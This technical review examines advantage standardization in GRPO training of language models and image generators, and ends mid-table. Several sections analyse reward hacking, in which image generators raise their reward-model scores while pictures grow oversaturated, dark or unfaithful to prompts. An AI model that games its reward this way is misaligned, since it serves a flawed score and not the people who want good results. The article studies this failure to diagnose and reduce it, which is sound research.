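*What Broke & Why* lists group variance among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero. The share of zero-variance groups is more useful if developers log all-right and all-wrong groups separately, since a shift from the first kind to the second would leave the total unchanged.

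### Replacing the group mean with a midpoint

Nie and colleagues address these groups by giving every correct response an advantage of 1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. This advantage equals 2R − 1, or twice the difference between the reward R and a fixed baseline of 0.5. Training now pushes down the probability of every response in an all-wrong group and pushes it up for every response in an all-right group. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K after 200 updates, with the range over random seeds in brackets. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

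| Group size | Standardized within the group | Fixed midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (26.5–30.6) | 73.8% (64.6–90.1) |
| 8 | 81.7% (80.9–82.2) | 85.8% (82.6–93.6) |

Each case had seven seeds, except the midpoint with groups of eight, which had five. Nie and colleagues call their baseline "DrGRPO", but it divides by the standard deviation, a step that Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO removes. The experiment therefore compares the midpoint with ordinary standardization and doesn't test centering alone.

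A gap of 45 points suggests that the two rules pursue different goals. For a single prompt, they don't. The pass rate p is the total probability of all passing responses, so averaging the gradient term *g* over passing or failing responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{fail}] = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability of passing responses and lowering the probability of failing ones both move the policy along ∇p on average, where p is the probability that a response passes. Any rule that does one or both, with strengths that depend only on how many responses passed, therefore has the same expected direction on that prompt. Nie and colleagues prove that the update from all-wrong groups under the midpoint raises pass@G, the probability that at least one of G responses passes. Since pass@G equals 1 − (1−p)^G,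 any update that raises p also raises pass@G.

For groups of four, the two rules give prompts nearly the same relative weights, but the midpoint's expected updates are about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large. At a pass rate of 25%, Nie and colleagues calculate an expected update of 2.0∇p with the midpoint and 1.425∇p with standardization. Their formula gives a coefficient between 1.40 and 1.50 for standardization at every other pass rate, while the midpoint's coefficient is always 2.

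Most of the gap must then come from step size and random variation in sampling. The logged run had four groups per update, and 69% of groups were empty, so an average of 1.2 groups contributed a reward gradient to each standardized update. If the empty groups fell at random, almost a quarter of updates had no reward gradient. With the midpoint, every response in every update moved the policy.

The untrained model scored only 25.5% on the main test, but it was right 81.4% of the time on 200 of the same questions with random sampling and room for 512 tokens. Under these conditions, one model trained with standardization reached 85.3% and one trained with the midpoint reached 93.2%, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 on the main test. Many failures in the main test may therefore have been answers that ran too long or lacked the marker the checker looked for. If so, most failed responses shared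 a fault the model could easily avoid. Making all of them less likely would then have worked unusually well, because much of the probability they lost would have gone to responses that pass.

The recovery at G = 8 shows that the group mean can work with pass/fail rewards, but those runs changed more than group size. They also accumulated gradients over eight batches per update instead of four and cut responses off at 192 tokens instead of 256. On MATH-500, a harder test, the midpoint averaged 29.3% over three seeds at that group size, compared with 32.3% for standardization. The midpoint runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the standardized runs all scored between 32.0% and 32.8%.

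The midpoint also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. After training with it, Qwen3.5-2B still scored 17.4%, which Nie and colleagues attribute to correct answers being too rare to learn from in 200 updates. They didn't compare the midpoint with methods that draw a new group when the first one has zero variance. Their results are good evidence against using very small groups with few prompts per update, but weak evidence that the midpoint is better in general.

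### The skew in the groups that remain

Once zero-variance groups drop out, the remaining groups give a distorted picture of the pass rate. For centered pass/fail rewards, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* derives the average baseline in mixed groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G}$$

With a pass rate of p = 0.1 and a group size of G = 8, the mixed groups have an average pass rate of about 0.18, because the 43% of groups with a mean of zero have been removed. A mixed group of eight has a pass rate of at least 12.5%, so a prompt that the policy solves less often than that always looks easier than it is.

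The next table compares the average centered advantage in mixed groups of eight with the value that the true pass rate would give.

| Pass rate | Correct response | With true pass rate | Wrong response | With true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.79 | −0.90 |

In groups with mixed rewards, rare successes on hard prompts get too little credit, and rare failures on easy prompts are penalized too little. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* argues that the policy therefore learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

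The size of the error suggests a milder reading, in which the skew appears only when mixed groups are considered alone. On the hard prompt, a success gets seven-eighths of its proper value, the same factor, 1 − 1/G, by which the group mean scales the expected gradient. Failures on that prompt get too large a penalty in mixed groups but none in all-wrong groups. Their average advantage over both is −0.0875, which is also seven-eighths of the proper value. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* itself notes that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

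Its correction brings in the policy's history. A running estimate C tracks average accuracy over past batches and adapts faster when recent estimates have varied more. The method compares each group's pass rate μ with C and multiplies the advantages by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\mu - C|}$$

where λ is a constant. In a group below C, the exponent is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. Above C, the signs are the other way round. If past accuracy is 50% and one of eight responses passes, the success counts 1.45 times as much and each failure 0.69 times as much, before λ.

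Adding this to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 25.7% to 27.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. On two programming benchmarks, the average rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each model. History accounts for only part of the gain, since Qwen3-4B still reached between 47.8% and 48.1% on the mathematics benchmarks with C fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving rare successes more weight, even when that weight doesn't depend on history.

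The running accuracy comes from outside the group, so two groups with the same spread of rewards can now have different effects. However, the multiplier never changes the sign of an advantage, and it can't give a zero-variance group nonzero advantages, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the policy got worse, C would fall too.

### Drawing again until the group is mixed

The best-known remedy is resampling. *DAPO* generates more groups than it needs, discards those whose responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The paper adds its techniques to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 42% with the other changes and to 50% once resampling was added. Because resampling came last, the comparison doesn't show how much it would have helped on its own or in another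 order.

This remedy only discards the group, so prompts whose responses are all wrong or all correct still contribute nothing to the gradient. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that resampling therefore biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty, but it adds no such bias compared with ordinary GRPO. Replacing groups that have no gradient scales up the expected update by the same factor for every prompt. The main benefit is less noise in each update.

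If developers record rewards only for the groups that the filter keeps, the average reward they see shifts toward the middle of the range. Suppose a policy's pass rate on every prompt falls from 10% to 2%. In groups of eight that contain both passes and failures, the average reward falls only from 0.176 to 0.134, so a drop of four-fifths looks like a drop of about a quarter. The number of groups drawn per kept group is a better warning sign, since it rises from 1.8 to 6.7. But it would rise by the same amount if the pass rate went from 90% to 98%, so developers need the unfiltered reward to see both the size and the direction of the change.

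*Reinforce-Ada* draws more responses for harder prompts, which can turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one by finding a rare success. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes 69 responses to have an even chance of at least one success. When resampling finds a success, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases its advantage because finding it took many attempts. The extra responses supply new information about which answers are better, but the resulting advantages are still relative to the group.

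### Adding a response that nobody wrote

Two other remedies keep the zero-variance group but change its statistics. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one more response with the highest possible reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse for groups in which every response is correct, adding rewards of zero that belong to no actual response. The table shows the advantages the eight real responses then receive. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for the correct response.

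| Rule | None of 8 correct | 1 of 8 correct | All 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standardization | 0 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0 |
| Fixed midpoint | −1 | 1, −1 | 1 |
| One imagined perfect response | −0.35 | 1.87, −0.53 | 0 |
| Two added zeros, in all-right groups only | 0 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.50 |

The imagined perfect response restores some information about level, since an all-wrong group no longer looks like an all-right one. With graded rewards, it restores less than one might expect. If all G responses earn the same reward *r*, below a maximum of 1, each one's advantage is

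$$\frac{-(1-r)/(G+1)}{(1-r)\sqrt{G}/(G+1)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

The method still divides by a standard deviation, which cancels the shortfall 1 − r. Eight responses with a reward of 0.9 therefore get the same advantage, −0.35, as eight with a reward of 0. The advantage indicates that a uniform group is imperfect, but not how far it falls short.

Lowering the probability of every response in an all-wrong group is also risky, because the lost probability can go to responses of any quality. When Nan and colleagues tried an earlier method that gives every failure an advantage of −1 and every success 0.1, one of their runs collapsed, and the number of fully solved questions dropped sharply. Their own method keeps standardization to avoid this, and it clips negative updates more tightly than positive ones, at 0.16 instead of 0.24. The gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were modest. Accuracy on AIME 2025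 was 10.9%, compared with 10.0% for both GRPO and DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, their method solved 60% of the problems and the other two solved 53%, a difference of two problems out of thirty.

For the opposite case, Yang and colleagues trained their models only on about 4,300 MATH problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. The next table shows average scores over eight benchmarks.

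| Training on the solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with three added zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO with two wrong solutions written by the model | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Adding zeros helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. On the larger model, Yang and colleagues also tried one, two, eight and a random number of zeros, and every version did worse than GRPO, scoring between 32.36 and 36.60. The zeros restore the group's level, and adding more of them increases the advantage of the correct responses, but those responses all receive the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish among them. This can do harm because the gradient of p is zero when p is 1, which makes the expected push zero. Each update then contains only noise, which favors the correct responses that happened to be sampled over equally correct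 ones that were not.

For the last row of the table, Yang and colleagues had the policy write incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight, which creates a contrast between good and bad reasoning. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution penalizes sound reasoning, and it gave averages of 27.70 and 33.38, below ordinary GRPO for both models.

The number of written failures doesn't reflect how good the policy is, because the developers fix it in advance. The failures also come from a different prompt that asks for a mistake, so the guarantee for responses sampled from the policy doesn't cover them. They helped less on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average rose from 24.97 to 25.63. They also helped in mixtures, raising the average from 37.97 to 39.78 when 40% of the training problems were already solved.

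### Looking for differences between tokens

The last type of remedy uses differences in the responses that the reward doesn't measure. Many of these methods use entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. Entropy is high where several continuations are about equally likely, which often happens where a line of reasoning could branch.

Yu and colleagues start by measuring how much more probable each token is under the current policy than under the reference policy. In a zero-variance group, they make the update positive if the shared raw reward is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. They then sort the tokens of all the responses into ten bins by the share of the response's total entropy accumulated up to each token, and standardize the values within each bin.

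The raw reward restores one bit of information about its absolute level, because all-right and all-wrong groups with the same tokens now produce exactly opposite pushes on token probabilities. But the second standardization makes the pushes in every bin average to zero. In an all-right group, training therefore makes the tokens the policy has come to favor most more likely and others less likely, even though every response was correct. The method has no direct evidence that the tokens it made less likely were worse.

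With this method, Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 22.9%, compared with 18.1% for GRPO, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 30.3%, compared with 27.1%. Each result comes from a single seed. The method also changes the weights of tokens in mixed groups, so these gains don't show how much the zero-variance groups contributed.

More direct comparisons suggest that entropy alone adds little. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested RL-ZVP, which derives the missing advantages from token entropy. RL-ZVP raised the average on language tasks from 28.7 to 29.0 for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 47.4 to 47.5 for a two-billion-parameter model. The same paper describes LENS, which penalizes wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them. In an all-wrong group, the penalties therefore reflect both that every response failed and how confident the model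 was in each one.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces uncertainty with an estimate of whether each token is correct. When trained only on zero-variance groups, its method scored 3.2% higher on average than RL-ZVP. The checker gives every response in these groups the same reward, so the result depends on how well the estimate separates good steps from bad ones.

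## Image generators whose scores rise while picture quality falls

A group of images that all get the same score has no effect on the model. But if the scores differ by even a thousandth of a point, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the differences to the usual size. Researchers who train image generators have blamed this enlargement for pictures that turn dark or garish while their scores rise. Their examples show pictures getting worse, but most of their experiments change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much damage the division does.

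Many current image generators use flow matching, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, with a network predicting the direction of each step. Normally the same starting noise always leads to the same picture, which leaves no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds fresh noise at every step, so each step becomes a draw from a probability distribution, and GRPO can raise or lower the probability of the steps that led to a picture. All the steps of one picture get the same advantage, as the tokens of a text response do.

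### When the score gap is smaller than the error

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of four images scored by CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. One group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

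This would do little harm if the scores were exact. The next table adds the same four errors, none larger than 0.005, to both groups.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | +0.004 | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| Close group, correct score | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.369 |
| Close group, measured score | 0.370 | 0.365 | 0.369 | 0.364 |
| Close group, advantage | 1.18 | −0.78 | 0.78 | −1.18 |
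| Spread-out group, correct score | 0.360 | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Spread-out group, measured score | 0.364 | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| Spread-out group, advantage | −1.20 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 1.20 |

The errors don't change the order of the images in the spread-out group. In the close group, the worst image gets the strongest upward push and the best image gets the strongest downward push, and both pushes are about as large as the correct ones in the spread-out group. Centering alone would also get the order wrong in the close group, but the largest push there would be 3.5 times smaller than in the spread-out group.

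*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) puts this in a formula. If correct scores vary within a group with variance Var(f) and the reward model adds independent errors with variance τ², then

$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Errors therefore account for τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of the variance in the advantages. With a typical error of 0.003, that share is about 7% for the spread-out group and 88% for the close one.

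A steady drift toward darkness requires a reward model that consistently scores dark images higher, even if only slightly. Independent errors make training noisier, but they favor bright images in some groups and dark ones in others, so their effects largely cancel over many groups.

Standardization can make such a bias matter more. Suppose the reward model adds 0.002 to the score of any dark image. In one group, half the images are dark and they are otherwise equal. In another, the images are equally bright, but half follow the prompt and score 0.04 higher. Subtracting the group mean gives advantages of ±0.001 in the first group and ±0.02 in the second, so following the prompt counts twenty times as much as darkness. Dividing by each group's standard deviation then makes the advantages ±1 in both groups, so darkness counts as much as following the prompt.

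This happens only because σ differs between the groups. If σ were equally small in all of them, common optimizers such as Adam would largely cancel the effect of dividing by it, because they scale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. The only change would be that the reward would carry more weight relative to a KL penalty.

### Pref-GRPO

In the best-known account of the problem, *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the enlarged advantages "illusory" and describe them as a root cause of reward hacking in image generators. They write the group's gradient as 1/σ times a sum over centered rewards and conclude that its size is proportional to 1/σ. But when scores move closer together, the centered rewards shrink in the same proportion as σ, so the advantages stay at their usual size. A group with close scores has no more influence than a typical group, though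 that is still too much given how little information its scores carry.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. All eight started from the same noise, which probably made them more alike and their scores closer. One set of runs used HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between images. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures grew unnaturally dark as the score rose. The researchers point out that HPSv2, whose scores were more tightly clustered, failed first. That fits their account, but the two models also differ in what they reward.

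Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model looks at every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of other images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

The method then standardizes the win rates the way GRPO standardizes scores. The table compares the resulting models. UniGenBench, a test by the same team, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet each requirement. GenEval and T2I-CompBench also test whether images match their prompts, while ImageReward and the aesthetic score rate the images more generally.

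| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 plus CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not reported | 1.39 | 6.35 |
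| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The pairwise judge gave the best result in every column. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench were in text rendering (from 34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (from 32.05 to 44.09). The comparisons also took more computation, raising reward time per step from three to seven seconds with groups of eight, and from five to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

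ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose in every run, including those that produced oversaturated or dark pictures. Either these metrics fail to detect the damage or the tested model versions had little of it. For HPSv2, the clearest numerical sign of damage is a drop from 83.90 to 75.20 on UniGenBench's style questions. For UnifiedReward, the style score rose, so the only evidence of darkening is example images.

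### What the win rates change

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates work because they spread the rewards out. But the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation, which removes the wider spread. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, and their advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Eight nearly identical images therefore get the same advantages as eight very different ones, so win rates enlarge a negligible gap at least as reliably as standardized scores do.

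The fifth row of the table helps separate the effects of the method's two changes. In that row, the team kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but used its scores only to decide which image won each comparison. This gained 0.70 points on UniGenBench over training on the scores directly, and switching to the pairwise judge gained another 5.14. On GenEval, the two steps gained 0.85 and 2.40. So most of the improvement on these tests came from a better judge.

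Wang and colleagues report that turning scores into win rates visibly reduced the darkening. They take this as support for their diagnosis, but it may point to a different one. The conversion keeps the order of the images and changes only the spacing between them. If one image scores far above seven near-ties, standardizing the scores gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. Standardizing the win rates instead lowers the top image's advantage to 1.53 and spreads the others from −1.53 to 1.09. The conversion therefore reduces the influence of outliers but increases that of tiny gaps, so if it reduced the darkening, outliers may have done more harm than tiny gaps.

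A further experiment suggests that random errors in the comparisons have little effect. When the team reversed each comparison with 10% probability during training, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above that of every run trained on scores.

### Flow-GRPO and an absolute term

In *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured a much clearer loss of quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward from GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. They then rated pictures for a separate set of prompts using DeQA, a model that scores image quality. Their own method is called VGPO.

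| Training | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| VGPO, no KL penalty | 0.97 | 3.45 | 0.94 | 5.23 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| VGPO with KL penalty | 0.96 | 4.05 | 1.09 | 5.41 |

Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO raised the reward from 0.63 to 0.95 while image quality collapsed. With the penalty, it reached the same reward and kept nearly all the quality, though *Flow-GRPO* reports that training takes longer.

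The collapse is weak evidence against standardization, because the reward did not measure picture quality. A crude picture with three clearly separate red cubes can earn the maximum reward, and the covariance formula for centered updates shows that anything the reward ignores can decline if it correlates with lower reward. A second task in the same paper supports this reading. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences, Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty raised DeQA from 4.07 to 4.16 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24. Training divided by σ in both tasks, but pictures got worse by these measures only when the reward ignored quality.

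VGPO changes two things. First, it scores intermediate steps as well as the finished picture. At each step, it directly produces a rough version of the final image and has the reward model score it. It adds up the scores from that step onward, discounting later ones, to get a value Q for the step. Steps with a Q above the picture's average get a larger weight, ω.

The second change adds an absolute term to the advantage. With μ and σ now the group's mean and standard deviation of Q at one step, and *k* a constant chosen for each task, the formula is

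$$\omega_i\,\frac{(1+k\sigma)\,Q_i - \mu}{\sigma} = \omega_i\left(\frac{Q_i - \mu}{\sigma} + k\,Q_i\right)$$

The first term in the parentheses is the ordinary standardized advantage. The second depends on the value itself, so it remains when all the images in a group are equally good. Shao and colleagues wanted to keep training from stalling in such groups and to stop small gaps from becoming large advantages. They give an example in which σ was 0.0008. But the formula still divides by σ. In the close group, with correct scores from 0.366 to 0.369, the advantages become −0.98, −0.08, 0.82 and 1.71 if those scores are taken as Q with *k* = 1 and equal step weights. The gap between the worst and best images is 2.69, compared with 2.68 before.

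The absolute term doesn't give a poor group a negative advantage either. If all eight images have a value of 0.2, each gets an advantage of 0.2, and if all have a value of 0.9, each gets 0.9. Both groups are pushed upward, but less strongly when the images are bad. If we ignore the step weights, the part that all images share averages out over many samples, as any baseline does. The rest of the added term is *k* times the ordinary gradient of the raw values, which gives large gaps more weight than small ones. On average, VGPO therefore mixes a standardized update with an unstandardized one.

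The ablation tests the two changes separately on a task that rewards correctly rendered text, without a KL penalty.

| Training | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| With step values only | 0.94 | 3.86 | 0.73 |
| With the absolute term only | 0.94 | 3.88 | 0.86 |
| With both (VGPO) | 0.95 | 3.98 | 0.90 |

Flow-GRPO lost 0.41 points of DeQA. The absolute term alone restored 0.22 points and step values alone restored 0.20, so about half the loss was reversible without any absolute term. On ImageReward, the absolute term recovered almost the whole loss, while step values recovered about half. Pictures were also better with the absolute term in a separate comparison at equal text accuracy, so less training progress doesn't fully explain the gain. Every version kept the division by σ.

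### Two opposite diagnoses

Wang and colleagues attribute the falling picture quality to the pursuit of absolute scores, so they replace those scores with comparisons. Shao and colleagues add an absolute term because they attribute the problem to the lack of one. Both groups report better pictures, although their explanations seem to contradict each other.

The first explanation misdescribes GRPO, whose advantages don't include the absolute reward level. GRPO reinforces images that score above their group's average, and scores rise over the run because each new group comes from a policy that has already moved toward the higher-scoring images in earlier groups. A reward model that consistently favors dark images can push the policy toward them whether it scores images or selects the best ones. The second explanation is right that the level is missing, but the added term does not restore it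 in the expected update.

The two remedies have different effects and are compatible. Win rates limit the influence of outliers, and Pref-GRPO pairs them with a better judge. VGPO gives some extra weight to groups with larger gaps. Both papers claim that dividing by a small σ causes reward hacking, but neither experiment tests this, because neither compares a run that divides by σ with an otherwise identical run that doesn't.

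### Removing the standard deviation

*GARDO* (2025) comes closest to such a test for image generators. Dropping σ from the advantage reduced reward hacking and improved scores on metrics outside the training reward, while the training reward stayed high and rose almost as fast. Amplified gaps therefore seem to be part of the problem. But *GARDO* calls the change "insufficient on its own", and its full method adds a KL penalty that applies mainly to images where the reward model is uncertain. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys many other remedies, from tighter clipping to extra rewards that detect visual artifacts, which suggests that dividing by σ is one cause among several.

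Experiments on language models show similar results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing σ improved both quality and variety when a learned reward model supplied dense, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning, found that removing σ made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered and had little effect when they varied widely. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), centering rewards without dividing by σ also led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards, though the higher rewards could reflect reward hacking.

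Removing the division by σ can also backfire when training combines several rewards, because it can leave one of them with too little influence to be learned. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, the model never produced the correct format, though the untrained model had done so 4.74% of the time. Its accuracy was 29.26%, close to ordinary GRPO's 30.18%. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them gave the best results, with 80.66% correct format and 32.81% accuracy.

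### Super-linear advantage shaping

Sun and colleagues think that centering alone doesn't go far enough, because small and unreliable gaps still count in proportion to their size. Their method, super-linear advantage shaping, raises each centered reward to a power greater than one and keeps its sign:

$$\tilde A_i = \mathrm{sign}(R_i - \mu)\,|R_i - \mu|^{1+\gamma}$$

The rule comes from letting the policy move further per step in directions with large advantages. The method also scales by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep the size of updates stable. In an example with two groups of CLIP scores, the gaps between scores are ten times as large in one group as in the other. Under standardization, both groups push the policy equally hard. The group with larger gaps pushes ten times as hard under centering, and 100 times as hard under the new rule with γ = 1.

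They compared it with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores as the reward. On GenEval, DanceGRPO lowered FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it slightly to 0.67. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the score from 0.42 to 0.51, and the new method raised it to 0.53.

The new method gave only partial protection. On the long prompts of a newer version of UniGenBench, FLUX.1-dev scored 69.22 before training, 65.72 after DanceGRPO and 68.32 after the new method. Its style score fell from 90.37 to 79.24 with DanceGRPO and to 83.55 with the new method. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower overall scores to training data made up mostly of short prompts. Another possible cause is that the rule discounts small errors but strengthens large ones. If the reward model greatly overrates a stylized picture,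 the exponent strengthens the push toward that style. The experiments didn't test centering alone, so it's unclear from them whether the exponent adds anything to the removal of the within-group division.

### Reward hacking without within-group division

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that reward hacking has other causes. They compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group of near-ties can't influence training as much as a group with large differences. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator, with a reward model trained on about five million human votes, and separately with PickScore. In both cases, the reward kept rising while quality soon leveled off and then fell.

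To measure quality, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each trained model's pictures with those of the original model, so a 50% win rate means no change. At their best checkpoints, the two models won only 50.7% and 46.1% of comparisons. Both fell below 50% on faithfulness to the prompt and kept getting worse, though aesthetic ratings held up for the model trained on human votes. Ban and colleagues explain that a single preference score lets gains in beauty make up for missing content, and beauty is easier to improve. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, they added a reward for correctly rendered text to the preference score. Win rates were even lower there, at 26.6% and 33.4%.

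The team kept the same advantage formula but changed the reward, adding a checklist of everything the prompt asked for and a penalty for unrequested additions that applied only to prompts calling for strict adherence. These changes raised the win rate on FLUX.2-dev from 50.7% to 64.2% with the reward model trained on votes, and from 46.1% to 58.1% with PickScore. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the team chose the best checkpoints using the same prompts it reports results on, but the gains are much larger than the margins of error. An audit of 205 remaining failures still found garbled text and a drift toward photorealism in images meant to be drawings.

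## Rewards that are themselves comparisons

In most of the runs described so far, each response received its own score, and developers could log the average. For essays, research reports and other work without a right answer, some developers now have a judge compare the policy's responses to the same prompt with one another instead. A response's reward then depends on how many of the others it beats, as in Pref-GRPO. This reward has no absolute level even before standardization, so its average can't show whether the policy is getting better or worse.

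### From verdicts to numbers

Suppose the policy gives four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. A judge compares them in pairs, and its verdicts all fit the order A, B, C, D, from best to worst. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) compares several ways of turning such verdicts into rewards for agents that plan trips or write reports. The most thorough is a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of responses and each response's reward is its win rate w_i, the share of the others that it beats. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha et al., 2026) uses ranks instead, giving the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spacing the rest evenly between them.

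A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven comparisons, compared with 28 for a round robin. The tournament pairs responses at random, and the winner of each pair earns a point and advances. A single tournament can misrank responses. For example, suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C. If A is paired with B in the first round, B is eliminated without a point, while C can reach the final. Repeating the tournament with new pairings corrects this on average.

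| Response | Win rate | GOPO advantage | Points if A meets B first | Average points over many tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Standardizing the win rates gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same advantages as in the earlier example, where the responses met between one and four criteria. The numbers in the table could be the same whether all four responses were excellent or all four were dreadful.

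### An average that cannot move

Each comparison hands out exactly one win, and a round robin has G(G−1)/2 comparisons. The mean win rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)/2}{G-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The group's mean win rate is one half whether the judge is right, wrong or guessing, as long as a tie counts as half a win for each side. *ArenaRL* gives neither side a win for a tie, so its mean drops below one half when ties are common. This drop reflects how similar the responses seem to the judge and doesn't measure their quality.

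*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows that when rewards are themselves comparisons, the expected update is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Each update trains the policy to beat its current version. The improved version then becomes the opponent, so the win rate returns to one half.

The reward curve can stay flat while response quality steadily improves. An accurate judge gives better responses higher win rates, so the covariance between reward and quality, which drives centered updates, is never negative.

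But even correct comparisons can lower average quality when the size of the gap matters. Yu's example is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that yields 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble averages −1.1 but beats the safe option 90% of the time, so training on win rates favors it. GRPO with standardized rewards also chose the gamble in all 20 of Yu's runs, and only centered rewards without division by σ led to the safe option. In the earlier conflict between styles X and Y, win rates favor X because it wins on two prompts and Y on one, even though Y's win is worth ten points. Dropping the division by σ doesn't help when the rewards are win rates, because the comparison has already removed the size of the gap.

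### What a training log can show

The next table lists what common log entries reveal under each kind of reward.

| Logged quantity | Each response scored separately | Responses compared within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean advantage | Zero | Zero |
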